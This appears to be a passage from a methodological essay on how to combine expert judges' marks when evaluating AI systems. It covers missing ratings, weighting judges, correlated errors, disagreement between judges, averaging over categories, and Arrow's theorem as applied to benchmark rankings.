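| R | None | 2.00 | 2.00 |

P beats R whatever judge A thought of it, and Q at least ties with R. The order of P and Q depends on the missing marks, so ranking them requires assumptions about those marks.

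A system's average would be highest if every missing mark were the top mark, and lowest if every missing mark were the bottom one. The difference between these two averages is the share of marks missing times the range of the scale, which is 4 points on a scale from 1 to 5. If one of ten judges did not rate a system, the difference is 0.4 points, which may not matter. If one of three did not, it is 1.33 points, more than the difference between many neighbouring systems in a ranking.

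Bounds are often too wide to be useful because they allow for implausible ratings. A tipping-point analysis is more informative because it finds how wrong the model's predictions would have to be to change the result. The model predicts that B and C would have given Q a 3 and a 2. For Q to tie with P, both would have had to rate it 1.5 points higher than predicted. The organiser can then consider whether B and C might have skipped Q because they thought that highly of it, and can sometimes find out by asking them.

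### Using gaps or ranks instead of marks

Hochbaum and Moreno-Centeno compare papers using the differences between the marks each judge gave to pairs of papers. Their method chooses scores that deviate as little as possible from these differences and from the marks themselves, and they extend it to include judges' rankings. If the method uses only the differences and squares the deviations, and every judge rates the same number of papers, it produces the same scores as the item-and-judge-effects model. A practical advantage is that it also lists the pairs of papers on which judges disagree most.

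Ranks also discard the size of the gaps between scores. *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023) presents a rank-based method for benchmarks on which some systems have no score for some tasks. The method can treat judges in the same way as tasks. If a judge ranked Q above R and did not rate P, there are three possible complete rankings, with P at the top, in the middle or at the bottom. The method weights them equally, so P gets one-third of a win over Q and two-thirds of a win over R. It adds up these shares over all judges and ranks the systems by Borda count, in which each system earns points for the rivals it beats.

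In the worked example, P gets 4.33 points, Q 3.67 and R 1.00. The order is right, but only because two judges placed P above R and one placed Q above R. Suppose instead that A had marked P and R, while B and C had marked Q and R, all with the same marks as in the full table. P is still the better system, and the item-and-judge-effects model still ranks it first. The rank method now puts Q first because Q has more recorded wins over R. It can't use the size of the gaps, which was two points between P and R for A, but only one point between Q and R for B and C.

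Ranks make sense when the scores have no common unit, as on a benchmark that mixes accuracy with speed. They also reduce the influence of judges who use a wider or narrower range of the scale than others. But when a few experts use the same scale and many ratings are missing, ranks discard too much useful information, because they ignore how far apart the scores are.

### From design to report

1. **Decide what the score stands for.** It could be the average of the whole panel, or only of judges with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. This determines which empty cells are gaps and which are supposed to be empty.
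2. **Connect the table before marking begins.** Assign systems to judges by lot, subject to expertise and conflicts, and let the assignments overlap in a ring or have every judge mark several shared items of varied quality. Then run the analysis on made-up marks to see whether the program finds separate islands.
3. **Record the reason for every gap.** The form should offer separate answers for "not assigned", "conflict of interest", "outside my expertise", "too little evidence" and "ran out of time". Present the items to each judge in a different random order.
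4. **Look at the table while judges are still available.** One extra mark from the right judge can join two islands, and no later calculation can do that without an added assumption.
5. **Fix the main analysis before seeing the scores.** For a small panel, a random-effects model is usually enough. The many-facet Rasch model suits larger panels with many marks near the ends of the scale. Compute the raw averages too, and if the two rankings differ, find the judges and shared items responsible.
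6. **Test the gaps that may hide an opinion.** For "too little evidence" and unexplained blanks, calculate the bounds and the tipping point. If plausible missing marks could reverse two systems, report them as unresolved.
7. **Publish the number of marks beside each score.** Readers also need the reasons for the gaps, the estimated severities with their uncertainty, the raw and corrected scores, and any assumption used to join separate groups. If the organisers can release the table itself, they should leave the empty cells empty.

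## When does the average of the judges misrepresent them?

Even when every judge has marked every system, readers usually see only the mean mark in each category. The mean works well when the judges look for the same thing and make independent errors. It misleads when they share an error, and it hides disagreement between groups of judges.

### Why the mean is hard to beat

In 1906 Francis Galton studied 787 guesses at the weight of an ox. Their average was very close to the true weight, according to *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of fifty years of research on combining predictions.

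Part of this success is arithmetic:

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the judges − variance of their marks

Suppose an answer deserves a 4 and three judges give it 2, 4 and 5. Their mean is 3.67, which has a squared error of 0.11. This equals the judges' average squared error (1.67) minus the variance of their marks (1.56). Because a variance can't be negative, the mean's squared error is never larger than the judges' average squared error. The judge who gave a 4 did better than the mean, but organisers seldom know in advance which judge will do so.

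The mean also limits each judge's influence. With seven judges and a scale from 1 to 5, one judge can move it by at most 0.57 points.

Giving a careful judge more weight than a careless one can make the average more accurate, but only if the weights are estimated well enough. If two judges make independent errors with variances of 1 and 2, the best weights are 2/3 and 1/3, which give an error variance of 0.67, compared with 0.75 for equal weights. A weight of 5/6 for the better judge brings the variance back to 0.75. If the organiser estimates the weights from ten known answers and the errors follow a bell curve, the better judge's estimated weight could easily fall anywhere between 0.35 and 0.88.

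Forecasters call the persistent success of equal weights the "forecast combination puzzle". In the M4 forecasting competition, an equal-weight combination came third for yearly data. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that two sets of weights must differ by a surprising amount before their results differ meaningfully. In *The Simulacrum* (2026), a neural network that had learned to combine two forecasts beat their plain average in only 49 to 59% of cases. These results come from statistical forecasts, which people can later check against what happened. Judges' weights are even harder to estimate when there is no answer key.

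### Weighting judges by their record

Roger Cooke's Classical Model is the best-known way of giving better experts more weight. Experts answer the questions of interest and also calibration questions from their field, whose true answers the organisers know or will learn. They give a central estimate and a range of likely values for each quantity.

The method scores each expert on statistical accuracy and information. Statistical accuracy is, roughly, the probability that someone with well-judged ranges would miss at least as often as this expert did. If seven of ten true values fall outside an expert's 90% ranges, that probability is about 1 in 110,000. The information score rises as the ranges get narrower. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and in the usual version experts below a cut-off for accuracy get no weight.

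Researchers disagree about whether weighting judges by performance works better than weighting them equally. Performance weights did better in 44 of 45 early studies. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this comparison used the same questions and the same formula that had set the weights. When Robert Clemen tested the weights on each calibration question after setting them with the others, performance weights won in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they extended the analysis to 40.

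Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, reply that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights, because dropping a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight when predicting that question. They analysed 33 newer studies, using 80% of the calibration questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 studies, compared with 32 when the same questions were used to set and test the weights.

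Those 26 wins depend on a score that multiplies statistical accuracy by informativeness. On the held-back questions, the performance-weighted ranges were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but only three-quarters as statistically accurate. An organiser who worries most about overconfidence could reasonably prefer equal weights. An earlier analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues offers simpler evidence for weighting. The truth was closer to the performance-weighted median in 74% of predictions, although these came from repeatedly splitting the same studies.

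Moderate weights may be safer than extreme ones. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) simulated eight experts and twenty calibration questions. With an optimised cut-off, one or two experts got almost all the weight, and the panel gained little or nothing on new questions. Without the optimisation, weighting reduced the error score by 13 to 19%.

Much of the benefit comes from asking experts for ranges. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) used answers from 530 experts to 580 calibration questions. Averaging the experts' whole distributions with equal weights improved the predictions by 46% compared with averaging their central estimates. Weighting the experts by performance raised the improvement to 65%.

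Most panels that mark AI answers can't use this method, because qualities such as empathy have no known correct mark to calibrate against. A panel that estimates what AI can do could use test questions that AI systems have already attempted, provided the experts haven't seen the results. Weighting judges by how well they agree with the rest of the panel is no substitute, because it would penalise a lone judge who was right. Baret and colleagues add that weighting experts by performance may alienate them.

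Equal weights are riskier when some judges are much worse than others. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) used AI models as the experts and found that equal averaging was competitive when all of them were strong but became fragile when unreliable ones were added.

### Errors that don't cancel

An error that every judge makes survives averaging completely, and an error that judges partly share survives in part. If each judge's error has variance σ² and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ, the error variance of the mean of k judges is

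σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

The average of k judges whose errors have a correlation of ρ is as precise as the average of k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.3, seven judges are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones, and a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 3.3. In an example from *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026), twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges would. Their random noise still averages out, so the panel looks more precise but stays almost as biased as one member.

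Judges can share errors without talking to each other. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) notes that people who decide independently still tend to rely on similar information. Some crowds are also less accurate than Galton's. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) describes three experiments in which the mean guess was off by 1.8% for the length of a paper strip, 16.5% for the number of candies in a jar and 28.4% for the number of pages in a book.

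An organiser can't estimate this correlation from the rating table alone, because an error that judges share looks the same there as real quality. Recruiting judges with different training should lower the correlation. But Wang and colleagues stress accuracy as well as diversity, so adding unqualified judges is a poor way to get variety.

Extreme values cause a different problem when experts estimate open-ended quantities, such as costs or dates. If nine experts expect an event in 5 years and one expects it in 500, the mean is 54.5 years, which is far from every expert's forecast. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found such extreme errors so often in real expert data that averages of single-number forecasts got worse as experts were added. Marks from 1 to 5 can't produce errors that large because the scale limits how far apart judges can be.

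### One mean for very different panels

An answer can get a mean score of 3 because four judges all give it a 3 and agree that it is mediocre, or because two give it a 1 and two give it a 5, though none of them thinks it is mediocre. The usual alternatives to the mean are the median, or middle mark, and the trimmed mean, which here leaves out the highest and lowest marks. A majority vote reports the mark that more than half the judges gave.

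| Marks | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 5, 5 | 3.0 | 3 | 3.0 | None |
| 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 | 3.4 | 5 | 3.67 | 5 |
| 1, 1, 1, 5, 5 | 2.6 | 1 | 2.33 | 1 |
| 1, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 3.4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 |

The median and the trimmed mean don't show the even split either. With an even number of judges, the median is by convention halfway between the two middle marks, so here too it is a mark that nobody gave. A fifth judge would move the median to 1 or 5, depending on which side that judge agrees with.

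The median is most useful in the last row, where one judge differs sharply from the other four, but it is less precise than the mean. If errors follow a bell curve, the median of seven judges is about as precise as the mean of five. The median also takes few values on a five-point scale, so many systems tie. The evidence from forecasting is mixed. Wang and colleagues cite studies that support the mean, others that support the median and one that found no significant difference.

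A trimmed mean protects the score from a single careless or hostile judge while using more of the marks than the median does. Wang and colleagues report that it does well when individual forecasts vary a lot. But a trimmed mean would discard a lone score of 1 from a security specialist who had found a serious flaw.

Majority voting works well for yes-or-no questions if judges are right more often than not and their errors are not highly correlated. With seven independent judges, the majority is right 87% of the time if each judge is right 70% of the time, but only 29% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. On a scale with several levels, there is often no majority, and when there is one, the vote ignores how far the other scores are from it.

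The majority column differs in all five rows, but "None" would also be the result for marks of 1, 2, 4 and 5. Only the full distribution, meaning the number of judges who gave each mark, shows how a panel divided. It takes up more space, and in a small panel readers may guess who gave the only 1. Whether 1, 1, 5, 5 is better or worse than 3, 3, 3, 3 still depends on what the marks are for.

Cooke's method preserves a split between experts because it averages their probability distributions. If one expert is certain of 1 and another is certain of 5, the combined distribution puts half the probability on each. Averaging the lower ends of their ranges, and then the upper ends, would instead give 3 with certainty. Colson and Cooke report that averaging ranges this way failed a standard test of statistical accuracy in 18 of the 33 studies.

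### Is disagreement information?

Many researchers who work with human labels think averaging them destroys information. Barbara Plank introduced the term "human label variation" in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022). She prefers "variation" to "disagreement", which implies that the views can't all be right. Supporters of a related movement, perspectivism, want datasets to keep each person's label instead of reducing them to one. Jafari and colleagues apply the argument to their psychiatrists, who differed in whether they put safety, engagement or cultural background first. The researchers call averaged labels "arithmetic compromises" that erase these professional philosophies.

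The argument is strongest when experts' verdicts are the answer key for an AI system. Suppose the task is to flag harmful comments in a set of ten. Four are clear cases, each of which 90% of people find harmful, and six are borderline, each of which 60% find harmful. System P flags only the clear cases and system Q flags only the borderline ones. P agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time and Q 40% of the time. If the answer key is the majority verdict of a large panel, all ten comments count as harmful, so P scores 40% and Q scores 60%.

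Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, therefore advise researchers to score a system against each judge separately and then average the scores. This advice applies when there is no single right answer, or when missing an obvious case is worse than missing a borderline one. If a right answer exists and all mistakes are equally harmful, researchers should find out the truth, for example from a biopsy. If they can't, Resnick and colleagues prove that no panel size guarantees the right ranking. The reversal above comes from using the majority's answer. With numerical marks and squared errors, scoring against the panel's mean ranks systems in the same order as scoring against each judge and averaging the scores.

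The main objection to keeping every judge's score is that someone still has to decide whether to release the system. The distribution of scores can inform that decision, but the organiser needs a rule for using it. For a safety category, the rule could be to review any answer that gets a 1 or a 2 from at least two judges. An answer scored 1, 1, 5, 5 would then be reviewed, while one scored 3, 3, 3, 3 would not. A pass mark for the mean can't separate these answers because both average 3.

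Another objection is that some disagreement is simply error, and keeping it represents nobody's perspective. In *VariErr NLI*, the four labellers later upheld 88.6% of their own labels and reasons. Removing the ones they rejected raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. Removing labels that most of the other labellers rejected raised it to 0.69, but this is weaker evidence because deleting unpopular labels is bound to increase agreement among the rest. Even after the labellers' own corrections, the sentence pairs had an average of 1.5 different labels each, so much real variation remained.

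### Telling an error from a dispute

The most direct way to separate chance disagreement from lasting disagreement is to have judges mark some items again without seeing their earlier marks. If a judge's two marks for an item have an average squared difference of 1, while marks from two different judges have an average squared difference of 3, about a third of the disagreement between judges is chance and the rest is lasting.

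In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) had 16 crowdworkers label 200 disputed texts twice, two weeks apart. Two different people agreed 66.7% of the time, but people agreed with their own earlier labels only 74.2% of the time. Much of the apparent disagreement between people was therefore inconsistency within each person. Experts may be steadier, but researchers rarely check. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported self-agreement. In many of those studies, people judged the repeated items in the same session, when they may have remembered their answers.

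Abercrombie and colleagues suggest that people who are consistent with themselves but disagree with others probably hold different views, while disagreement both with themselves and with others points to an ambiguous item or careless work. Their test didn't confirm this. Two researchers classified the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but they often disagreed, and their labels had no clear relation to either kind of agreement. Repeated scoring can show that a difference between judges is stable, but it can't rule out that one of them misreads the rubric the same way every time.

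It also helps to check whether disagreement comes from the items or the judges. If everyone struggles with the same few items, those items probably need rewriting. Chew and colleagues modelled which labels the four people in VariErr accepted as valid. Of the variance that the model assigned to people and items, about 49% came from how readily each person accepted labels, 40% from the items and 10% from pairs of people who understood each other unusually well or badly. They conclude that the labellers had individual truths. The evidence looks more mixed, because the largest share may mostly reflect how strict each person was, and the items account for nearly as much of the variance.

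If a panel has lasting camps, the same judges will side together across many items. Four judges can split two against two in three ways, so without camps each pairing should occur about a third of the time. Chance would produce the same pairing on nine of ten evenly split items in only about one panel in 900. If A and B always give lower marks than C and D, they may only be stricter, but if they give lower marks on some items and higher marks on others, they are probably looking for something different.

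Judges in the same camp may agree with each other and still be wrong. Chew and colleagues warn that specialists might form one cluster and novices another, or that two people might agree because they use the same faulty shortcut. Sorting judges by background may also fail to reveal the camps. *Who and What?* (2026) suggests that individual reactions to particular items explain more of the variation in labels than people's characteristics or the items alone.

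Judges' written reasons are often the fastest way to find out why they disagree. In one VariErr example, four people judged whether a text saying that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each implies that they can cost as much as $5. One person said yes and gave the reason "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper", which all four later rejected, including the person who wrote it. Another said that the text contradicted the claim, but also withdrew that label later, although two colleagues found the reasoning sensible. Reasons can also show that judges disagree only about what the question means. The OECD's numeracy experts, for example, largely agreed about AI but interpreted the task differently.

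If the judges cite different facts to explain their marks, the organiser can check those facts. If they cite the same facts but weigh them differently, and stand by their marks on a second look, the organiser should report the split and decide openly which standard to apply.

### When discussion helps

Discussion can correct errors that averaging will not remove. A judge may point out that an answer recommends a dangerous dose, or that the rubric defines a word in an unexpected way. Baret and colleagues say that experts in a well-run discussion can move towards the view of whoever knows most about the issue. In a badly run discussion, they may become overconfident or fall into groupthink.

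The average can become less accurate when the judges' errors become more alike. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) cites research by Lorenz and colleagues showing that people's predictions become more correlated when they can see each other's, and that the group's accuracy can fall. This can happen even if every judge becomes more accurate. Suppose seven judges have independent errors with a variance of 1, so the error variance of their mean is 0.14. After a discussion, each judge's error variance drops to 0.6, but the errors now have a correlation of 0.5. The error variance of the mean is then 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5/7) = 0.34, more than twice what it was.

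The judges in this example would also agree more closely, so a higher coefficient after a meeting doesn't show that the meeting helped. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) makes the same point about people who label videos. Closer agreement can mean less arbitrary variation or the loss of meaningful differences.

Organisers can get most of the benefit by having judges mark alone, discuss facts and the meaning of the rubric, and then mark alone again. Baret and colleagues describe one such procedure, IDEA (Investigate-Discuss-Estimate-Aggregate), in which discussion serves mainly to clarify the task. The organiser should keep both sets of marks and ask for a reason for each change. A judge who raises a mark after learning that the answer did include a warning has corrected an error. If several judges move towards the group's average and can't name anything they learned,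 the first set of marks is probably the better record of the panel's views.

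## What does an average over categories hide?

Averaging over categories gives each system a single score that is easy to report and rank, but it hides which categories the system does well or badly in. The ranking may also depend on category weights that nobody discussed.

Suppose system X scores 5 for correctness and 1 for safety, and system Y scores 3 for both. Both average 3, but a hospital choosing a chatbot would be unlikely to treat them as interchangeable. To choose between them, it has to decide how much safety it would give up for an extra point of correctness.

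### What the mean assumes

A mean treats all steps on the scale as equal, and valuing them differently can change the ranking even when the judges' verdicts stay the same. X and Y tie only if going from 1 to 3 in safety is worth as much as going from 3 to 5 in correctness. If a 1 means a dangerous answer, the organiser might value the five marks at 0, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which lowers X's mean to 2.5 and puts Y ahead. If a 5 means a rare and brilliant answer, values of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 raise X's mean to 3.5 and put X ahead.

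A mean also treats a 4 as worth the same in every category. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) point out in *Vote'n'Rank* that accuracy and computing efficiency can't be added without first converting them to a common unit. Expert marks can have the same problem even though every category runs from 1 to 5, because work that earns a 4 under one rubric may earn a 3 under another. A mean can also include numbers that aren't marks. In the student paper competition that Hochbaum and Moreno-Centeno analysed, a 0 meant that an attribute did not apply to the paper. One judge gave a paper five marks between 6 and 9 and a 0 for analytical results, for an average of 7.6 without the 0 and 6.3 with it.

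Giving every category equal weight is still a choice of weights, and its effect depends on how the organiser divides the subject into categories. The psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies scored harm in two of their eight categories, once for likelihood and once for seriousness. In an equally weighted total, harm would count for a quarter and correctness for an eighth. Rofin and colleagues offer a version of their method that groups related categories and gives each group the same total weight, though someone still has to choose the groups.

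People usually argue for equal weights because they cause the fewest disputes. *An Assessment of Weighting Methodologies for Composite Indicators* (2012) compared weighting schemes for an index of economic well-being. The index's original weights did better in its tests than other explicit weights, but they were controversial, and the paper concluded that equal weights "remain least objectionable". Equal weights can be the least objectionable choice even if the categories don't matter equally.

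Finally, a mean lets gains in one category fully offset losses in another. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) explains that the ratio of two categories' weights is the rate at which one substitutes for the other. If correctness has 60% of the weight and safety 40%, an extra point of correctness makes up for 1.5 lost points of safety, whether safety falls from 5 to 3.5 or from 2.5 to 1. This compensation also affects what developers work on. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) notes that averaging rewards progress on easy tasks more than on hard ones. A developer who can easily raise correctness has little reason to work on a difficult safety problem.

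### Weight and influence

A category affects the ranking only to the extent that the systems differ in it. Here are three more systems, with equal weights for empathy and safety:

| System | Empathy | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 4.6 | 1 | 2.8 |
| T | 4.4 | 3 | 3.7 |
| U | 4.2 | 5 | 4.6 |

The ranking by average score matches the ranking for safety and reverses the ranking for empathy. It would match the ranking for empathy only if empathy had more than 91% of the weight. In general, if the categories are uncorrelated, each category's share of the variance in the average is proportional to its squared weight times its variance. With two equally weighted categories whose standard deviations are 1.0 and 0.2, the first accounts for 96% of the variance and the second for 4%.

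*Ratings and rankings* examined existing composite indicators and found that their stated weights hardly ever matched the variables' measured importance. But readers who see "50% empathy" will assume that empathy accounts for half the result.

An organiser can give the categories equal influence by dividing each category's scores by their standard deviation, but this has drawbacks. When systems are nearly equal in a category, much of the remaining spread is judging error, and dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies that error. The standard deviation also depends on which systems the panel scored, so adding a system can reverse the order of two others. A narrow spread may also be informative, since empathy is no reason to prefer one system if all of them are equally empathetic.

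Correlated categories cause a different problem. The psychiatrists' marks for the likelihood and seriousness of harm had a correlation of 0.91, so including both in a total counts nearly the same information twice. Changing the weights may not give each category the importance the organiser wants. If two categories have a correlation of 0.9, their weighted total has a correlation of at least 0.9 with each, even if one gets no weight. *Ratings and rankings* found that in most of the cases it studied, no set of non-negative weights could give the categories the importance developers had stated, because the categories were correlated.

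### Judges who agree on every mark but not on the order

Judges A and B both give system X a 5 for correctness and a 1 for safety, and both give system Y a 3 for each. If correctness has a weight of w and safety has the rest, X's weighted average is 5w + (1 − w) = 1 + 4w, and Y's is always 3. X therefore leads whenever correctness has more than half the weight. Judge A thinks correctness deserves 60%, which gives X 3.4 and puts it first, while Judge B thinks correctness deserves 40%, which gives X 2.6 and puts it second.

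Krippendorff's alpha is 1 in both categories, yet the judges rank the systems in opposite orders. No coefficient computed from the category marks can reveal this disagreement. If the organiser weights the categories equally, the published result is a tie, even though each judge thinks one system is better.

The paper competition may include a real example. Two judges' marks for five attributes of the same paper both averaged 7.8, but one judge gave it an 8 for overall contribution and the other gave it a 7. The first judge had given it a 10 for modelling and a 5 for writing, while the second had given it only 7s and 8s. The first judge may have cared little about writing, or the two may have understood "contribution" differently. Hochbaum and Moreno-Centeno combined the judges' own rankings of the papers with their marks for overall contribution, which they and the head judge considered the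 most important attribute. They left out the marks for the other five attributes, so those attributes could affect the result only by influencing a judge's ranking or contribution mark.

The organiser can find such disputes by asking each judge for an overall ranking as well as category marks, or by asking what weights the judge would use. The OECD consults expert groups on both the variables and the weights of its composite indexes. If the judges propose clearly different weights, the organiser can compute the ranking under each proposal and show readers where the rankings differ.

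### Other ways to combine categories

All the usual alternatives restrict or abandon compensation, and they treat X and Y differently.

| Method | Result for X and Y |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | Tie at 3 |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | Y leads, 3 to 2.24 |
| At least a 2 in every category | Only Y passes |
| Mean rank or Borda count | Tie |
| Pairwise majority | Tie |
| Partial order | No verdict |

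The geometric mean multiplies the n category scores and takes the nth root. X, which scores 5 for correctness and 1 in the other category, gets √(5 × 1) = 2.24, while Y, which scores 3 in both, gets √(3 × 3) = 3. This method penalises uneven scores, but a high score can still partly make up for a low one. If the categories are weighted, X leads when correctness has more than 68% of the weight, compared with 50% for the arithmetic mean.

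The geometric mean's main weakness is that it depends on where the scale starts. If the organiser numbers the same five levels from 0 to 4, X's geometric mean drops to 0, as does that of any system with a single bottom mark. The result also depends on whether the organiser combines judges or categories first. Suppose one judge gives a system 5 and 1 in two categories, and another gives it 1 and 5. Averaging the judges' marks first gives 3 in each category, and so a geometric mean of 3, but taking the geometric mean of each judge's marks first gives 2.24 for both judges.

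The choice between the geometric and arithmetic means may matter little near the top of real benchmarks. Rofin and colleagues re-ranked the systems on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two sets of language-understanding tests. Both means put the same seven systems in the top seven on each benchmark. The full rankings differed more. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.56 on GLUE and 0.45 on SuperGLUE.

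If each category has a minimum mark, high marks elsewhere can't make up for a mark below it. Minimums suit categories where a failure, such as dangerous medical advice, is unacceptable however well the system does elsewhere. But judging error can decide the result when a system is near the minimum, and each extra category adds another chance to fail. Suppose a system deserves 2.5 in each of eight categories, the minimum is 2, and three judges with independent half-point errors mark it. Its average mark will fall below the minimum in at least one category 29% of the time.

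Mean rank and the Borda count, which gives a system a point for every rival it beats in a category, always produce the same order. Neither requires equal steps or a common scale, but both discard the size of each lead. Other systems can also change the order of X and Y, even if no judge changes an opinion about either. Adding system W, which scores 2 in both categories, gives Y 3 points and X 2. Adding system Z instead, which scores 4 in both, gives X 2 points and Y 1.

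Rofin and colleagues took two random systems from GLUE's list of 30, added the others one at a time and counted how often the order of the first two changed. It changed about eight times per run on average with the Borda count and never with the arithmetic mean. The choice of ranking method also moved the human baseline on GLUE up by as many as 13 places.

Pairwise majority ranks one system above another if it scores higher in more categories. A third system can't affect that comparison. But the method ignores the size of each win, so with three categories, a system that wins two by a tenth of a point beats one that wins the third by four points. The results can also form a circle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found such a circle in the formal logic part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The results came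 from Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, a framework for testing language models on many measures.

| Place | Accuracy | Time | Length of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4 (65%) | Qwen1.5 (0.32 s) | GPT-3.5 (1.00 bytes) |
| 2 | Qwen1.5 (49%) | GPT-3.5 (0.41 s) | GPT-4 (1.17 bytes) |
| 3 | GPT-3.5 (40%) | GPT-4 (0.49 s) | Qwen1.5 (2.00 bytes) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length, so no ranking can agree with all three results. This cycle depends on GPT-3.5's answers being about a sixth of a character shorter than GPT-4's, a difference that counts as much here as GPT-4's lead of 25 percentage points in accuracy.

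A partial order ranks systems without weighing one category against another. Rodemann and Blocher (2024), in *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, rank one training algorithm above another only if it is better on at least one criterion and no worse on any other. If neither ranks above the other, the two are incomparable. By this rule, Z is above Y and Y is above W among the four systems here, while X is incomparable with all three.

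These verdicts hold for any weights, but there may be very few of them. If two systems' scores are unrelated across categories and never tie, the chance that one is better everywhere is 1 in 2 with two categories, but only 1 in 128 with eight. Positive correlations between categories raise that chance. A judging error of a tenth of a point in one category can also make a clearly better system incomparable with a worse one. When X and Y are incomparable, someone who has to choose between them learns only that the choice depends on their priorities.

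### Arrow's theorem

The faults of these methods are no accident. Around 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of combining rankings breaks at least one of five reasonable conditions if there are more than two options. Arrow was thinking of people's preferences, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) describes how others have applied the theorem to criteria. With categories in place of people, the conditions are as follows:

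- **Unrestricted domain:** the method works for every possible combination of category rankings.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a complete ranking, possibly with ties but without circles.
- **Weak Pareto:** if one system is strictly above another in every category, it is also above it overall.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no category whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the other categories show.
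- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the overall order of two systems depends only on how each category orders those two.

Pairwise majority violates the second condition because it can rank systems in a circle, and the partial order violates it because it leaves some pairs unranked. The Borda count violates the fifth condition. Ranking systems by correctness and using the other categories only to settle ties violates the fourth.

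The theorem doesn't apply to the arithmetic mean, because the mean uses scores and not just rankings. If X's safety mark rises from 1 to 2, X is still below Y in safety and above it in correctness, but their means are no longer tied. This violates Arrow's fifth condition, since the order hasn't changed in either category. A version adapted to scores requires only that two systems keep their order if their scores don't change, and the mean satisfies it. Hochbaum and Moreno-Centeno credit Keeney with proving in 1976 that averaging ratings meets all of Arrow's requirements, provided everyone uses the same rating scale.

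That proviso is essential because, as Amartya Sen showed, measuring the strength of preferences doesn't solve the problem unless those strengths can be compared between people. Ranking systems by their median grade also escapes the theorem, without assuming equal steps between grades, but "good" has to mean the same thing throughout. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a similar impossibility result holds if people may set very different thresholds for the same grade.

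A panel can therefore average its categories without running into Arrow's theorem only if a score of 4 is worth about the same in each. Using the same numbers in every category doesn't ensure this, but describing the levels by their consequences helps. A 2 in any category could mean, for instance, that a professional would have to correct the answer before anyone used it.

### How often rankings break down in practice

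Arrow's first condition is very demanding because an acceptable method has to handle every way the categories could rank the systems. Three categories can rank three systems in 2,197 ways, counting ties. Gordienko and colleagues argue that this requirement is unreasonable for AI benchmarks because real measures are related to one another. Their results from HELM show that rankings can fail easily, though they often don't.

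Pairwise majority produced at least one circle in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects. A subject counted if any three of six measures produced a circle among any three models. With 22 models, there are about 30,000 such combinations per subject, so one circle is not much evidence that pairwise majority fails in a typical comparison. In a separate test of 198,702 combinations of subject, models and measures, pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking 93.65% of the time, compared with 66.64% for random rankings.

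Circles were more common when the measures conflicted. With two accuracy measures and one of efficiency, 99.94% of the rankings were consistent. With one accuracy measure and two of efficiency, only 80.84% were. The first figure is unimpressive because two nearly identical accuracy measures will usually agree and form a majority, whatever the efficiency measure shows.

They also averaged each model's ranks for accuracy, time and length, and then added one model to the 15 most accurate. In 44 of the 57 subjects, adding a model could reverse the order of two existing models. In world history, adding Llama-2 dropped Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed only Claude 3 Opus down a place in the speed ranking.

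Both problems disappear if the organiser uses pairwise majority and the category rankings are sufficiently alike in structure. Majority comparisons are never affected by a third model, which leaves only the circles. Any one of three conditions rules those out, although the first two require an odd number of measures:

- **Single-peaked rankings:** the models can stand in one line, for example from smallest to largest, so that each measure has a single best point and results get worse in both directions from it.
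- **Group-separable rankings:** within any set of three or more models, there is a group that each measure puts either entirely above or entirely below the rest.
- **Near-consensus:** any two measures disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

The measures can satisfy these conditions even when they rank different models first. On questions about human ageing, a newer GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, GPT-3.5 was the fastest and an older GPT-4 gave the shortest answers. The rankings are single-peaked if the models are ordered with the older GPT-4 in the middle, and the older GPT-4 beats each of the other two on two of the three measures.

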